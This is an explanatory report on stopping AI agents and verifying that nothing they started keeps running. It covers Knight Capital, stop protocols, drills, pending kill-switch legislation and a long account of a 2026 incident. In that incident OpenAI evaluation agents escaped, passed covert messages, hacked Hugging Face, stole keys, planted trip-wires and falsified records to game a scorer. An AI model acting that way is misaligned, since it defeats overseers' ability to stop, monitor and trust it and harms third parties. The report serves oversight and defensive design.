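A kill function cancels orders, but it cannot reverse completed trades. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on trades its software made in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the causes.

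Knight's system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In late July 2012, technicians installed new software that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. They missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked their work.

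From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded. From 212 customer orders, that server and the rest of the system produced four million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second.

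Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they restored the previous version of the software on the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers and incoming orders now triggered it there too.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, and would have to buy them back. Cancelling unfilled orders at that point would not have removed the losses, which came from these positions, but stopping sooner would have made them smaller. One account that collected the trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. The SEC also found that technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty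 system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in NYU's database of enforcement cases.

### Safe states to stop in

Some systems do harm if they stop at the wrong moment. For example, an agent might be converting a shop's million prices from dollars to cents by multiplying each one by 100. If an operator kills it after 400,000, a price of 1500 could mean $1,500 or $15. Restarting the job would multiply the first 400,000 prices a second time.

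A *safe state* is one in which a system can remain without causing harm until someone decides what to do next. The agent could create one by writing the new prices in a separate column and switching the shop over only when the column is complete. If the agent stops early, the shop keeps using the old prices, though the unfinished column will go out of date if staff change prices in the meantime.

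When an agent has to change data in place, it can work in small batches, each in its own transaction, and record the last batch completed. If updating a batch of 10,000 prices takes two seconds, the operator waits at most two seconds for a safe place to stop. This resembles a category 1 stop on a machine, which brings the moving parts to rest before cutting the power. The operator still needs a deadline after which the system forces a stop, in case the agent never finishes a batch. If the agent is destroying data, the operator should not wait at all.

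Stopping a service can harm people who rely on it but had no part in the fault. If an agent passes a hospital's prescriptions to its pharmacy, stopping it could leave patients without medicine. The safe state would be one in which staff have taken over the queue. Markets have a similar problem, so ESMA recommends that firms withdraw their orders gradually to limit disorder. A safe state also has to stay safe, unlike the standby mode at the Torrance refinery.

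### Abortable plans

An agent could also plan from the start for being stopped. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI that is told to paint a car pink and builds self-replicating nanomachines to do it. Pressing a shutdown button switches off the AI, but the nanomachines may carry on. In an *abortable* plan, the AI builds the nanomachines so that an abort command makes them and all their copies destroy themselves. The partly completed plan and the abort should together have as little effect on the world as possible.

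The conference planner could follow the same idea on a smaller scale by choosing refundable tickets, delaying the invitations until the venue is certain, and renting servers that shut down automatically after a week. Refundable tickets usually cost more, though, and an automatic shutdown could delete something that a colleague has since started using.

Deciding what an abort should clean up is harder. The Arbital entry *Low impact* describes measuring an AI's impact as the expected distance between the world that results from its actions and the world in which it does nothing. By that measure, the planner would have a lot to undo. The venue has turned away a wedding, the caterer has hired extra staff, and guests have bought train tickets. Some of these people would be worse off if the planner cancelled everything. An agent that took the measure literally might even try to hide the cancellation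 so that fewer people reacted to it.

The operator therefore has to decide which effects matter and who should pay. The operator can reasonably start by ending anything that keeps costing money or doing harm, such as the rented server, and then ask the people affected about the rest. The hotel, for example, may prefer a smaller event to a cancellation.

### Should the agent clean up after itself?

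The agent often has the best information about what it has done and why. It can also act quickly, which matters if the hotel's cancellation fee rises at midnight. Santos-Grueiro's tests give some indirect evidence that agents can find a permitted way forward when circumstances change. In 42 cases, a change during the task had invalidated the planned action, but the agent could fix this, for example by completing a missing step. GPT did so 30 times, Fable 29 and Sonnet 16, so even the best result left more than a quarter of the cases unresolved. Fable's 42 cases include 13 in which its provider refused to answer.

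However, the fault that made the operator stop the agent may also affect its clean-up. An agent that has confused two bookings could cancel the wrong one. Cleaning up can require permission to delete files and move money, and an operator would want to withdraw those permissions from a misbehaving agent. A deceptive agent could use the time allowed for clean-up to destroy evidence or to continue its work under another name.

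A system can use the agent's knowledge without leaving the agent in control. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent can request a return to an earlier state and must give a reason, but the request itself cannot change anything. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which works out the compensating actions when it first builds the plan, and STRATUS, which has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of the actions taken.

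The separate approach is the better default because it works whether the first agent is faulty, deceptive or gone. An agent in the middle of a delicate step, such as the price conversion, can reasonably finish it if nothing suggests that the agent is at fault. For everything else, the operator needs records the agent cannot alter and a credential, arranged in advance, that can cancel bookings but not make them. If the hotel accepts cancellations only from the account that made the booking, revoking the planner's access also removes the simplest way to cancel the rooms.

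## Verifying that nothing is left running or able to restart

Suppose the company has cancelled the planner's tasks, killed its processes, deleted its schedules, revoked its tokens and called off the hotel booking. Each step produced a confirmation, but only for one part of the planner's work. The company still needs to test the whole, just as a mechanic with two locks in place tests the press before touching it.

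### What common signals prove

The table adapts a comparison by Zhu and Wang.

| Signal | What it shows | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a cancellation | The service holding the task accepted or attempted the cancellation | The task itself, and any work it has passed on |
| Process exit | One process has ended | Remote tasks, timers, credentials and queued messages |
| Revoked token | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Tokens derived from it, and requests that a service has already accepted |
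| Empty queue | No messages are waiting in that queue | Messages still on their way, and messages that a worker has collected but not finished |

*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) documents gaps like these in widely used software. NATS, which passes messages between programs, can report no stored or pending messages while a worker that has already received one can still publish its result. Kafka, which stores streams of messages, has a similar gap between checking a permission and writing data. Santos-Grueiro paused a request after Kafka had approved it, then withdrew the permission. Every server in the test applied the withdrawal, but the paused request still wrote its data afterwards.

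A single label such as "stopped" can hide several of these gaps. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) separates seven facts: someone decided to stop the work, a system issued the instruction, the instruction left the sender's systems, the sender had identified the target as one that must receive it, the target received it, the target applied or refused it, and someone observed that the work had stopped. The paper is an individual's draft for the body that develops internet standards and is still a work in progress. Evidence for one fact does not establish the next, so a receipt from the hotel group does not show that the caterer received anything.

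### Ending one authority at several companies

Zhu and Wang ask whether the permission behind a piece of work can still cause a new effect, a narrower question than whether every agent is idle. They call the original grant of permission a *root*. *Root-scoped quiescence* means that a withdrawn root can no longer produce a new effect at any system on a declared list, and that every effect it produced during the shutdown has a record.

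Suppose the planner works under version 7 of the company's permission. At 12:00:00 the company records in a permanent ledger that version 7 has ended. From then on, nobody can use version 7 to issue a credential, delegate more work or widen an existing permission. The same entry fixes the lists of systems to check and of messages agents have already sent under version 7.

The hotel's booking system has not yet received this entry, so it can still accept bookings. At 12:00:03 it accepts one that was already on its way. At 12:00:05 it installs a fence against version 7. At 12:00:09 a worker that has just collected an old message from a queue tries to make another booking, and the fence blocks it. Khan compares such fences with the rising numbers that coordination services like ZooKeeper issue so that a storage system can refuse a program whose number is out of date.

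The protocol allows the booking at 12:00:03, but the hotel has to account for it by completing a receipt once the fence is in place. The receipt identifies the booking and shows that it came before the fence. The hotel's own log records which came first, so nobody needs to compare the hotel's clock with the company's.

Each provider then accounts for everything that carried the old permission, such as a task, a timer or a credential. Each of these may have ended, lost its ability to cause an effect, committed its effects before the fence, or moved to a different permission that is still valid.

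Messages between companies need separate accounting, and comparing totals isn't enough. Suppose the planner sent the caterer three messages before noon. If the caterer received one twice and another never arrived, the totals would still match at three. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique identity and require exactly one recorded outcome for it: the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. The job an accepted message started must also appear in the accounts.

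Finally, each provider signs a report on its fence, its carriers and its messages, stating how far through its log the report extends. A verifier combines the reports, which must all refer to the same shutdown and together cover every system on the list. Reports can arrive in any order and duplicates are harmless, but two different reports from the same source count as a conflict.

### A worker that serves two authorities

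Zhu and Wang's main example is a remote worker supported by two roots, one of which has had its permission withdrawn. Deleting the worker would interrupt legitimate work, but leaving everything on it alone could let jobs keep running under the withdrawn permission because the other is still valid. Zhu and Wang resolve this by recording which permissions would be sufficient for each job and which one it is using.

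Suppose the company's marketing and sales departments both use the hotel group's worker, and the company withdraws marketing's permission.

| Job on the worker | Permission it needs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Book rooms for the speakers | Marketing's | The job ends, or the fence refuses its next action |
| Send daily attendance figures, now under marketing's permission | Either department's | The job may continue after switching to sales' permission |
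| Sign a catering contract | Both departments' | The job cannot continue, because sales' permission alone is insufficient |
| Book a sales dinner | Sales' | The job continues unchanged |

Moving the attendance job from marketing to sales takes more than changing a label. The system has to check that sales' permission is current, authorise the remaining work again and move the job in one indivisible step. The job itself must stay the same, so that it can't use the move to gain access to sales' customer list. Anything the job has started elsewhere needs to move separately or as part of the same step.

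This precision requires the worker to record the permissions behind every job before anyone needs to stop it. Without those records, the operator has to choose between interrupting sales and leaving the result uncertain.

### Three verdicts

The verifier can return "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". "Quiescent" requires complete evidence that nothing can still use the old permission to cause a new effect. "Not quiescent" means the verifier found a specific problem, such as an open task or a message with no recorded ending. "Indeterminate" means it found no specific problem, but evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

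A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If the caterer reports an open order and the hotel doesn't reply, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the order is open whatever the hotel says. Distinguishing the two also helps the operator decide what to do, since an open order has to be closed and a hotel that hasn't replied has to be called.

A verifier must never count a timeout as success. Suppose the hotel's system doesn't respond to queries and has no fence. It may have no work left, or it may hold a booking request that will run tomorrow morning. The verifier gets no response in either case, so any rule that returned "quiescent" in the first would also return it in the second. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can avoid this problem using only the evidence from other systems.

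Waiting longer helps only if the delay itself removes the hotel's ability to act, as a trusted expiry time can. Abak similarly notes that a record of a missed deadline shows only that no acknowledgement had reached the checker by a certain time. The target may still have received the instruction. Counting timeouts as success would also make passing easiest for systems that had crashed or lost their connection.

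However, a provider that never recovers can keep the verdict at "indeterminate" forever. An operator may then reasonably isolate the provider and get on with other work. Zhu and Wang allow this as long as the operator doesn't change the verdict.

### Testing the protocol

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 cases on a local ledger. In the cases that compared ways of stopping, a separate worker process had already scheduled an action before anyone intervened. The controller sent a cancellation, and the worker acknowledged it but then attempted the action anyway. Two more cases tested whether the fence survived a restart and whether it stopped a process using an old view of the ledger.

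| What the controller did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancelled and withdrew the permission, without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Cancelled, withdrew the permission and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |
| Withdrew the permission and installed a fence, then restarted the ledger | 0 of 1 |
| Withdrew the permission and installed a fence, against a process with an old view of the ledger | 0 of 1 |

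The worker scheduled the action at the same point in each of the first three rows, so the fence explains the difference. These few cases demonstrate a mechanism, but they can't show how often cancellation fails. The other ten cases mostly tested the accounting. For example, two cases with missing evidence stayed "indeterminate". Another example involved a job that either of two roots could support, and the job continued under the second root after the first ended.

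A separate program checked the records of all 17 cases, and its results matched the expected outcomes. Zhu and Wang then altered recorded runs in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the shutdown had begun. They recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have exposed the changes, so the checker had to detect that the events broke the rules. It rejected all 44 altered records. However, they designed both the protocol and the checker, so a mistake in their understanding could affect both.

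The test used no outside providers or network requests, and its "effects" were entries in a local record, so it does not show that a real hotel or cloud company could supply the necessary fences and reports. Current agent software offers little help. Zhan and colleagues compared seven frameworks and protocols and found that all the checks before an action run inside the agent's own software rather than at the system that carries out the action.

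Even a valid certificate has limits. The worker may still be working for another customer. The conference may be half organised, and bookings made before the fence still stand. The certificate also does not erase what the agent has read or shared, or cover physical consequences outside the listed systems.

### Shutting down from protected records

Lu describes a more controlled setting, where an evaluator tests agents inside a contained environment. When a test must stop, a shutdown controller cancels tasks, disables schedules and revokes access, using protected records of each agent's work and permissions. It does this for agents helping with the evaluation as well as the one under test, because a helper may also have started work or behaved unsafely.

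An independent verifier then checks the result. Lu points out that checking a specific safety condition can be easier than performing the agent's task. A simple program can check whether an agent's process is still running, even if the agent can solve problems the program's author cannot. This is encouraging for overseeing very capable systems, but Lu notes that it does not apply to every safety property. Deciding whether a saved note will influence another agent, for example, may take considerable judgement.

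The verifier should report what it checked, what evidence it used and what it could not resolve. In an emergency, the controller should stop the activity first and let the verifier check afterwards. People need to check the configuration before testing resumes, and again if the relevant parts of it later change.

Incomplete records have a different effect in Lu's setting than in Zhu and Wang's. An evaluator who controls the whole environment can shut down unrelated tasks along with the suspect ones, which is wasteful but fairly safe. The conference company can't shut down the hotel group, so if records are missing, its verdict is "indeterminate". Lu presents the patterns as designs and reports no tests of them.

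Abak requires that an independent observer be controlled by neither the system that sends the stop nor the system that applies it. A separately named program may not meet this requirement. If the hotel group's "audit service" shared administrators and storage with its booking system, one fault or one dishonest employee could affect both.

### Other work on closure evidence

Zhu and Wang describe *Bounded Agent Closure*, a 2026 proposal by Moon Lee for checking submitted evidence about an agent's authority, execution, commitments and operational state against a declared definition of closure. The check does not carry out the shutdown, so a company could use Zhu and Wang's protocol to stop the work and collect the evidence, then run a checker of this type on it.

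Santos-Grueiro addresses an earlier question, whether a provider's controls make a truthful confirmation possible. The tool EffectBound takes a model of the provider and returns a workable strategy, a proof that none exists, or "unsupported" if the evidence behind the model is too weak. A company could use such an analysis before giving a provider any work, while it can still choose another.

Santos-Grueiro also accepts a weaker end state than a complete stop, in which a pending action may still finish if it can produce only the approved result. For example, an agent may have permission to merge a reviewed change into a software project on GitHub. GitHub's own interface can block the merge if the code has changed since the review. The tool that Santos-Grueiro tested, which connects agents to GitHub, lacks this option and could merge code that nobody had reviewed. Letting an approved action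 finish is reasonable when a permission ends routinely. If the operator suspects that the agent has misbehaved, blocking the merge is safer, because the approval may have been based on something the agent wrote.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) uses a separate verifier to check whether an agent has enough evidence to give its final answer. This doesn't verify shutdown, because an agent could pass the check and still leave a test program running.

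Official guidance is less detailed. *Decommission*, part of an addendum on agents to the Australian government's AI technical standard, tells agencies to shut down each agent's processes securely, decommission its data or memory, and remove or repurpose its tools, logs and resources. The list is useful, and agencies could add a test for each item. The logs should go last, since the verifier may need them.

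### What a check can miss

The most dangerous gap is a carrier that nobody has registered. If the planner opened an account with a print shop and no record of it exists, the shop won't be on the list of systems to check. Every listed system could pass, and the verifier could return "quiescent" while the shop prints posters. If a listed provider doesn't respond, the verdict is at least "indeterminate". Abak warns that completing a list of targets does not prove that the list covers every place where an agent could act. The company could look for omissions in records that the agent doesn't write, such as payments and outgoing network connections.

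A proof can have the same weakness. Santos-Grueiro's first model of Kafka treated the withdrawal as complete once every server had applied it. That was true of the permission checks, but the model left out the later step where Kafka writes the data, and the paused request exposed the mistake. Santos-Grueiro then added a gate that blocks new uses of the old permission and confirms the withdrawal only after earlier requests have finished. In the test system, this closed the gap for one common kind of write without delaying unrelated requests.

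With opaque providers, the operator's best option is often to limit what the provider can still do. The company could cancel the payment card the print shop holds or block the shop's access to the company's files. These measures do not show that the shop has stopped, but they reduce the harm if it hasn't. Contracts could help more, since a customer can require a fence and a signed report before any agent sends work.

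If a copy of the agent on another computer uses the withdrawn permission, the fences block it wherever they exist. If the copy has a different permission, the shutdown does not cover it. The copy may also be hard to find. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) includes the difficulty of locating an agent among the reasons US authorities couldn't rely on cutting its electricity. It also cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

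An agent that interferes with the check could make an incomplete shutdown look complete, so the verifier and its evidence must be out of the agent's reach.

### Trying to start the work again

A search for leftovers finds only the kinds it was designed to detect. The industrial try-to-start test adds a direct attempt to make the machine move, and software can be tested in a similar way. After the shutdown, a tester could trigger each old schedule by hand, send an event to each webhook, restart the computers and try the old credentials on every service that used to accept them. The tester would then check the receiving systems for effects instead of relying on the agent's own status page. Zhu and Wang's experiment was similar, in that the worker attempted the forbidden action after the fence was in place.

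The test action must be harmless if it succeeds. The operator who tested the concrete mixer started it with a cleaner inside, and a careless software test could send a real payment. A tester could instead try to reserve a fictitious room in a test account, as long as the test account uses the same fence as the real one.

A refusal can also have an unrelated cause. The booking system might refuse the request because the tester mistyped the room number, just as a blown fuse can keep a press still while its supply is live. A mechanic checks that a meter works by trying it on a circuit known to be live. Similarly, the software tester can send the same request twice, first with a valid permission, which the system should accept, and then with the withdrawn one, which it should refuse. If the system refuses both, the test hasn't shown that withdrawing the permission blocks the request.

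Some triggers fire only after a delay, so the tester should watch for longer than the longest known delay, such as the five minutes of silence before the replacement planner starts. The tester should trigger monthly and yearly jobs by hand.

### Shutdown drills

A drill can measure how well the whole process works. One person sets up and lists several harmless leftovers, such as a background process, a scheduled task, a job delegated to a partner company and a spare credential. The shutdown team then has to find and remove them without seeing the list. Afterward, the first person removes anything the team missed.

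If the team finds all 20 planted leftovers, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, because a team that misses 14% of leftovers would still find all 20 about 5% of the time. Finding all of 100 planted leftovers would lower that limit to 3%. Both limits assume that real leftovers are as easy to find as planted ones, which is probably optimistic. The drill should also record the time from the shutdown order to the last effect on an outside system, since that is how long an agent could keep doing harm.

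Industry has a way to think about how often to test. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point to the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants under hazardous conditions. Such a system may sit unused for years, so a fault can go unnoticed until the day someone needs it. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and a test every T years finds and fixes them, the chance that the system is broken when needed is approximately

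P ≈ λT/2

because a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. With one fault every five years, λ is 0.2. Yearly tests leave a chance of about 10%, and monthly tests leave less than 1%. The formula assumes that faults appear at random, whereas software often breaks when someone changes it. A company should therefore also test after each significant change to its agents, credentials or providers.

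People also need practice. In-Q-Tel (2026), a US non-profit investor that works with intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-play exercises where participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes situation. Such an exercise could reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to disconnect a system, which was one of the problems at Knight Capital. It can't show whether the caterer's software will refuse an old credential, so the company also needs live drills with the caterer.

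## How OpenAI stopped its agents after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack when agents running on those models got out of the test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them pass the test. OpenAI carried out one shutdown before this intrusion and another after it, and learned from the incident what its shutdowns could miss.

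### The alert on 27 June

The agents got their software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran inside its research network. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but since May some had been leaving one another messages on the server. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed the messages around 26 May, and also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

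On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They saw agents using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, and they kept it for another week. Their access was discovered only because their activity overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July.

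A test of hacking ability is bound to set off security alerts, which may be why the staff were not more worried. But they already knew that the agents were communicating in a way the test did not allow, and pausing one evaluation to investigate would have caused little disruption.

### The first shutdown

On 5 July, responders investigating the failure found an unauthorised user account, programs that had been added and settings that had been changed. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had removed a login that many agents shared, blocked the parts of the server with the known flaw and restricted what agents could request. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory.

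After the repair, three attempts to reach the internet through the server failed around midday on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. But the failed attempts had shown only that those particular requests no longer worked. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. By 16:01 they had a new message board, with the messages in a different form, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

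The shutdown had also left in place the agents' reasons for misusing the server. ExploitGym still contained tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The models' training was a further problem. The main model, an unreleased research model, had been in training while agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels, which probably made a new message board more likely. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists deleting the old messages among the steps OpenAI took in early July. That removed saved information that could restart the work, but a habit of improvising channels would remain in the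 model's weights, even for a new agent with no memory of the old board.

### How the attack on Hugging Face ended

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR employees wrote it with one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack.

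Early on 12 July, a large share of these agents stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. By that morning, all the main coordinators it had identified were gone. Activity fell sharply, but other agents continued and downloaded some of Hugging Face's private source code just after midnight on 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access later that day.

The work could survive the loss of individual agents because much of it was on the message board. About ten hours after the main board began, its founder gave a newcomer a file of its research, and the newcomer later coordinated hundreds of agents. Some agents set up automatic "trip-wires", which sent information about the test's scoring system to the board after the agents had stopped running. Someone who checked only for live agents would have missed the trip-wires.

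Agents were also still active inside OpenAI's network. On 13 July they stole the key that the package server used to sign administrator credentials. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected.

### The alert on 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected to the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took control of a machine that hosted the package server, created a new administrator account and read 956 stored secrets. Some of these were credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, which might have allowed the agents to interfere with the evidence that responders needed to confirm a stop.

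In a separate run that day, agents using a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server's storage, and used it to create a new administrator credential. Revoking the old credentials would not have prevented this, because anyone with a valid signing key can create new ones. OpenAI also had to replace the key.

If this was the key stolen on 13 July, the first shutdown could not have removed the material, which did not exist until a later break-in that OpenAI had not noticed.

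### The second shutdown

The second shutdown took ten days. In the table, a *pod* is a group of containers that run together, a *repository* is a storage area on the package server, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights saved during its training.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed | What remained | How the remainder came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Active ExploitGym runs | Accounts, pods and message boards that agents had created | Responders investigated the affected systems |
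| 20 July | Six pods, 311 repositories, 22 administrator accounts and all new ExploitGym runs | The models, and files and credentials outside OpenAI | Responders examined an outside account where agents had stored files |
| 23 July | Reportedly all workloads of the research model's family | At least one checkpoint still in use | OpenAI found it by 29 July but does not explain how |
| 25 July | All training and inference of the research model and models derived from it | The same checkpoint | As above |
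| 29 July | The remaining checkpoint | Saved weights in restricted storage | OpenAI kept them deliberately |

OpenAI's response on 20 July was much closer to lockout than its first response. On 5 July, it had repaired the server and soon let the evaluations restart. This time, it prevented ExploitGym from launching, removed the package server from the agents' environment and at first blocked all their outgoing network access. It also began rebuilding the compromised cluster. Rebuilding is slower than deleting the accounts and programs that responders have found, but it can also remove ones they have missed, as long as nobody copies them into the new system.

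Stopping the runs did not remove everything the agents had created. One administrator account lasted until 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the evaluations.

The checkpoint found on 29 July shows that a report of a complete shutdown can be wrong. Staff had reported six days earlier that every workload in the model's family was off. OpenAI describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", so a search for heavy use could easily have missed it. Checking every computer able to run the model against a list of every saved copy would have been a better test. OpenAI does not say what the checkpoint was doing, and nothing indicates that it took part in an attack.

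It is also unclear why OpenAI had to stop training and inference on 25 July if all the workloads had ended on the 23rd. Perhaps the earlier report did not count models derived from the research model.

OpenAI moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it found elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. According to METR, OpenAI said even its own researchers could not use the research model. This restriction made a restart less likely, but it also prevented METR from running its own tests on the model. OpenAI did not shut down GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the intrusion. It offered that model to customers with more safeguards than it had used in the tests.

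### Cleaning up at other companies

Stopping the evaluations at OpenAI could not remove the program that the agents had installed on Hugging Face's servers, which collected new commands from a public dataset. It could keep running without the agents until Hugging Face removed it or cut it off. Hugging Face also needed to replace the credentials the agents had stolen for its cloud accounts, private network, source code and messaging system.

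On 20 July, responders found some of these credentials in the agents' outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two after discovering the attack, and had seen the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI realised only then that its agents were probably the attackers.

The storage account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI arranged to preserve the agents' files as evidence and remove them from public view. Agents had also taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and connected it to Hugging Face's private network. Modal confirmed that its platform was secure. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in Artifactory and test the repairs, which also matter to other companies that use the software.

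Another organisation came to public attention in September. Arete News' *OpenAI 'rogue AI' incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, of activity that had targeted the agency's system more than 16,000 times. OpenAI's August report had not named UNCTAD. The agency responded by calling for mandatory reporting of such incidents.

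### What OpenAI knew

Before 19 July, OpenAI did not know that its agents had built a second message board, attacked Hugging Face or stolen the server's signing key. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company already used this kind of monitoring in July, but mainly for internal coding work.

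OpenAI had other information, but nobody used it to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* cites the internal team's observations in May and the decision on 27 June. Both times, someone at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board.

In the first shutdown, information was not passed on. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand its importance. If they had, they might have repaired the server and also asked why the agents were communicating. The night shift on Piper Alpha similarly did not know about the missing valve.

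Stopping the run on 27 June would have denied OpenAI's agents a week of administrator access, but it might not have prevented the intrusion. If OpenAI had then made the same repairs and restarted the same evaluations, agents could have built another message board a week earlier than they did.

### The independent reviews

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. If METR is right, putting the solutions out of reach would not have removed the reason for the attack, and fixing the impossible tasks would have been more useful.

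The two accounts also differ on whether agents falsified their records. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 transcripts and found at least 96 in which the recorded command or its result was false. All the cases it saw were small tests, and it acknowledges that the search missed some. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs used by its graders and monitors. The two statements may concern different runs or different logs. Even so, METR's finding is a good reason not to rely on an agent's transcript when looking for what the agent has left behind.

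OpenAI and METR agreed to limit the investigation to events up to 13 July and to exclude OpenAI's response. METR therefore did not check whether the second shutdown was complete.

In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, reviewed the incident in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The review draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's report and wider research, so it is not an independent check of the shutdown. The panel concludes that stopping these agents does not show that people could control more capable ones. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, counts being unable to reliably stop an AI system as loss of control.

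OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but the panel considers it part of a wider problem with how companies train agents. The panel's view is more convincing because Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during tests, as Axios notes.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats the incident mainly as a failure of the models rather than of OpenAI's oversight. Staff could have stopped the run on 27 June and chose not to, which supports this objection. However, oversight does not fully explain why agents built a new message board within two days of the evaluations resuming. OpenAI's training had encouraged that behaviour, and repairing the server did not change it.

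## What laws and laboratories require of a shutdown

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's staff decided for themselves what to stop, how quickly, and when to report that they had finished. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government make some of these decisions. The bill, like most laws and company rules on shutdowns, deals more with stopping a model than with finding what the model's agents have left running.

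### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop a system's inference, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

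The bill does not define "shut down". It lists stopping inference separately, so shutting down presumably means something more, but a company could reasonably disagree with DHS about what. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, reads it as covering AI agents, and the bill's definition of an AI system does include software that uses AI to operate autonomously. But the text doesn't mention subagents, scheduled tasks, credentials, effects on other companies' systems, or training, which OpenAI eventually had to stop in July. DHS could fill these gaps in its rules. It would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards, but it would have up to 180 days to do so, and companies might have to build the capability three months before they saw the standards.

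DHS could order a company to use these capabilities once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and a system hiding its actions from monitoring. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of the system's operation), notify users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. It would have to do all this "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline.

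After the company's confirmation, DHS would have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is the bill's best feature, because the company's word would not be enough. But the inspectors would be checking whether the company had obeyed the order, so a company ordered to stop inference could pass while a program an agent had launched was still running on a customer's server.

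Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model, but it also means the company can restart it. The bill sets no conditions for a restart and doesn't specify who may approve one. Lockout, by contrast, has detailed rules about who may remove a lock and what they must check first.

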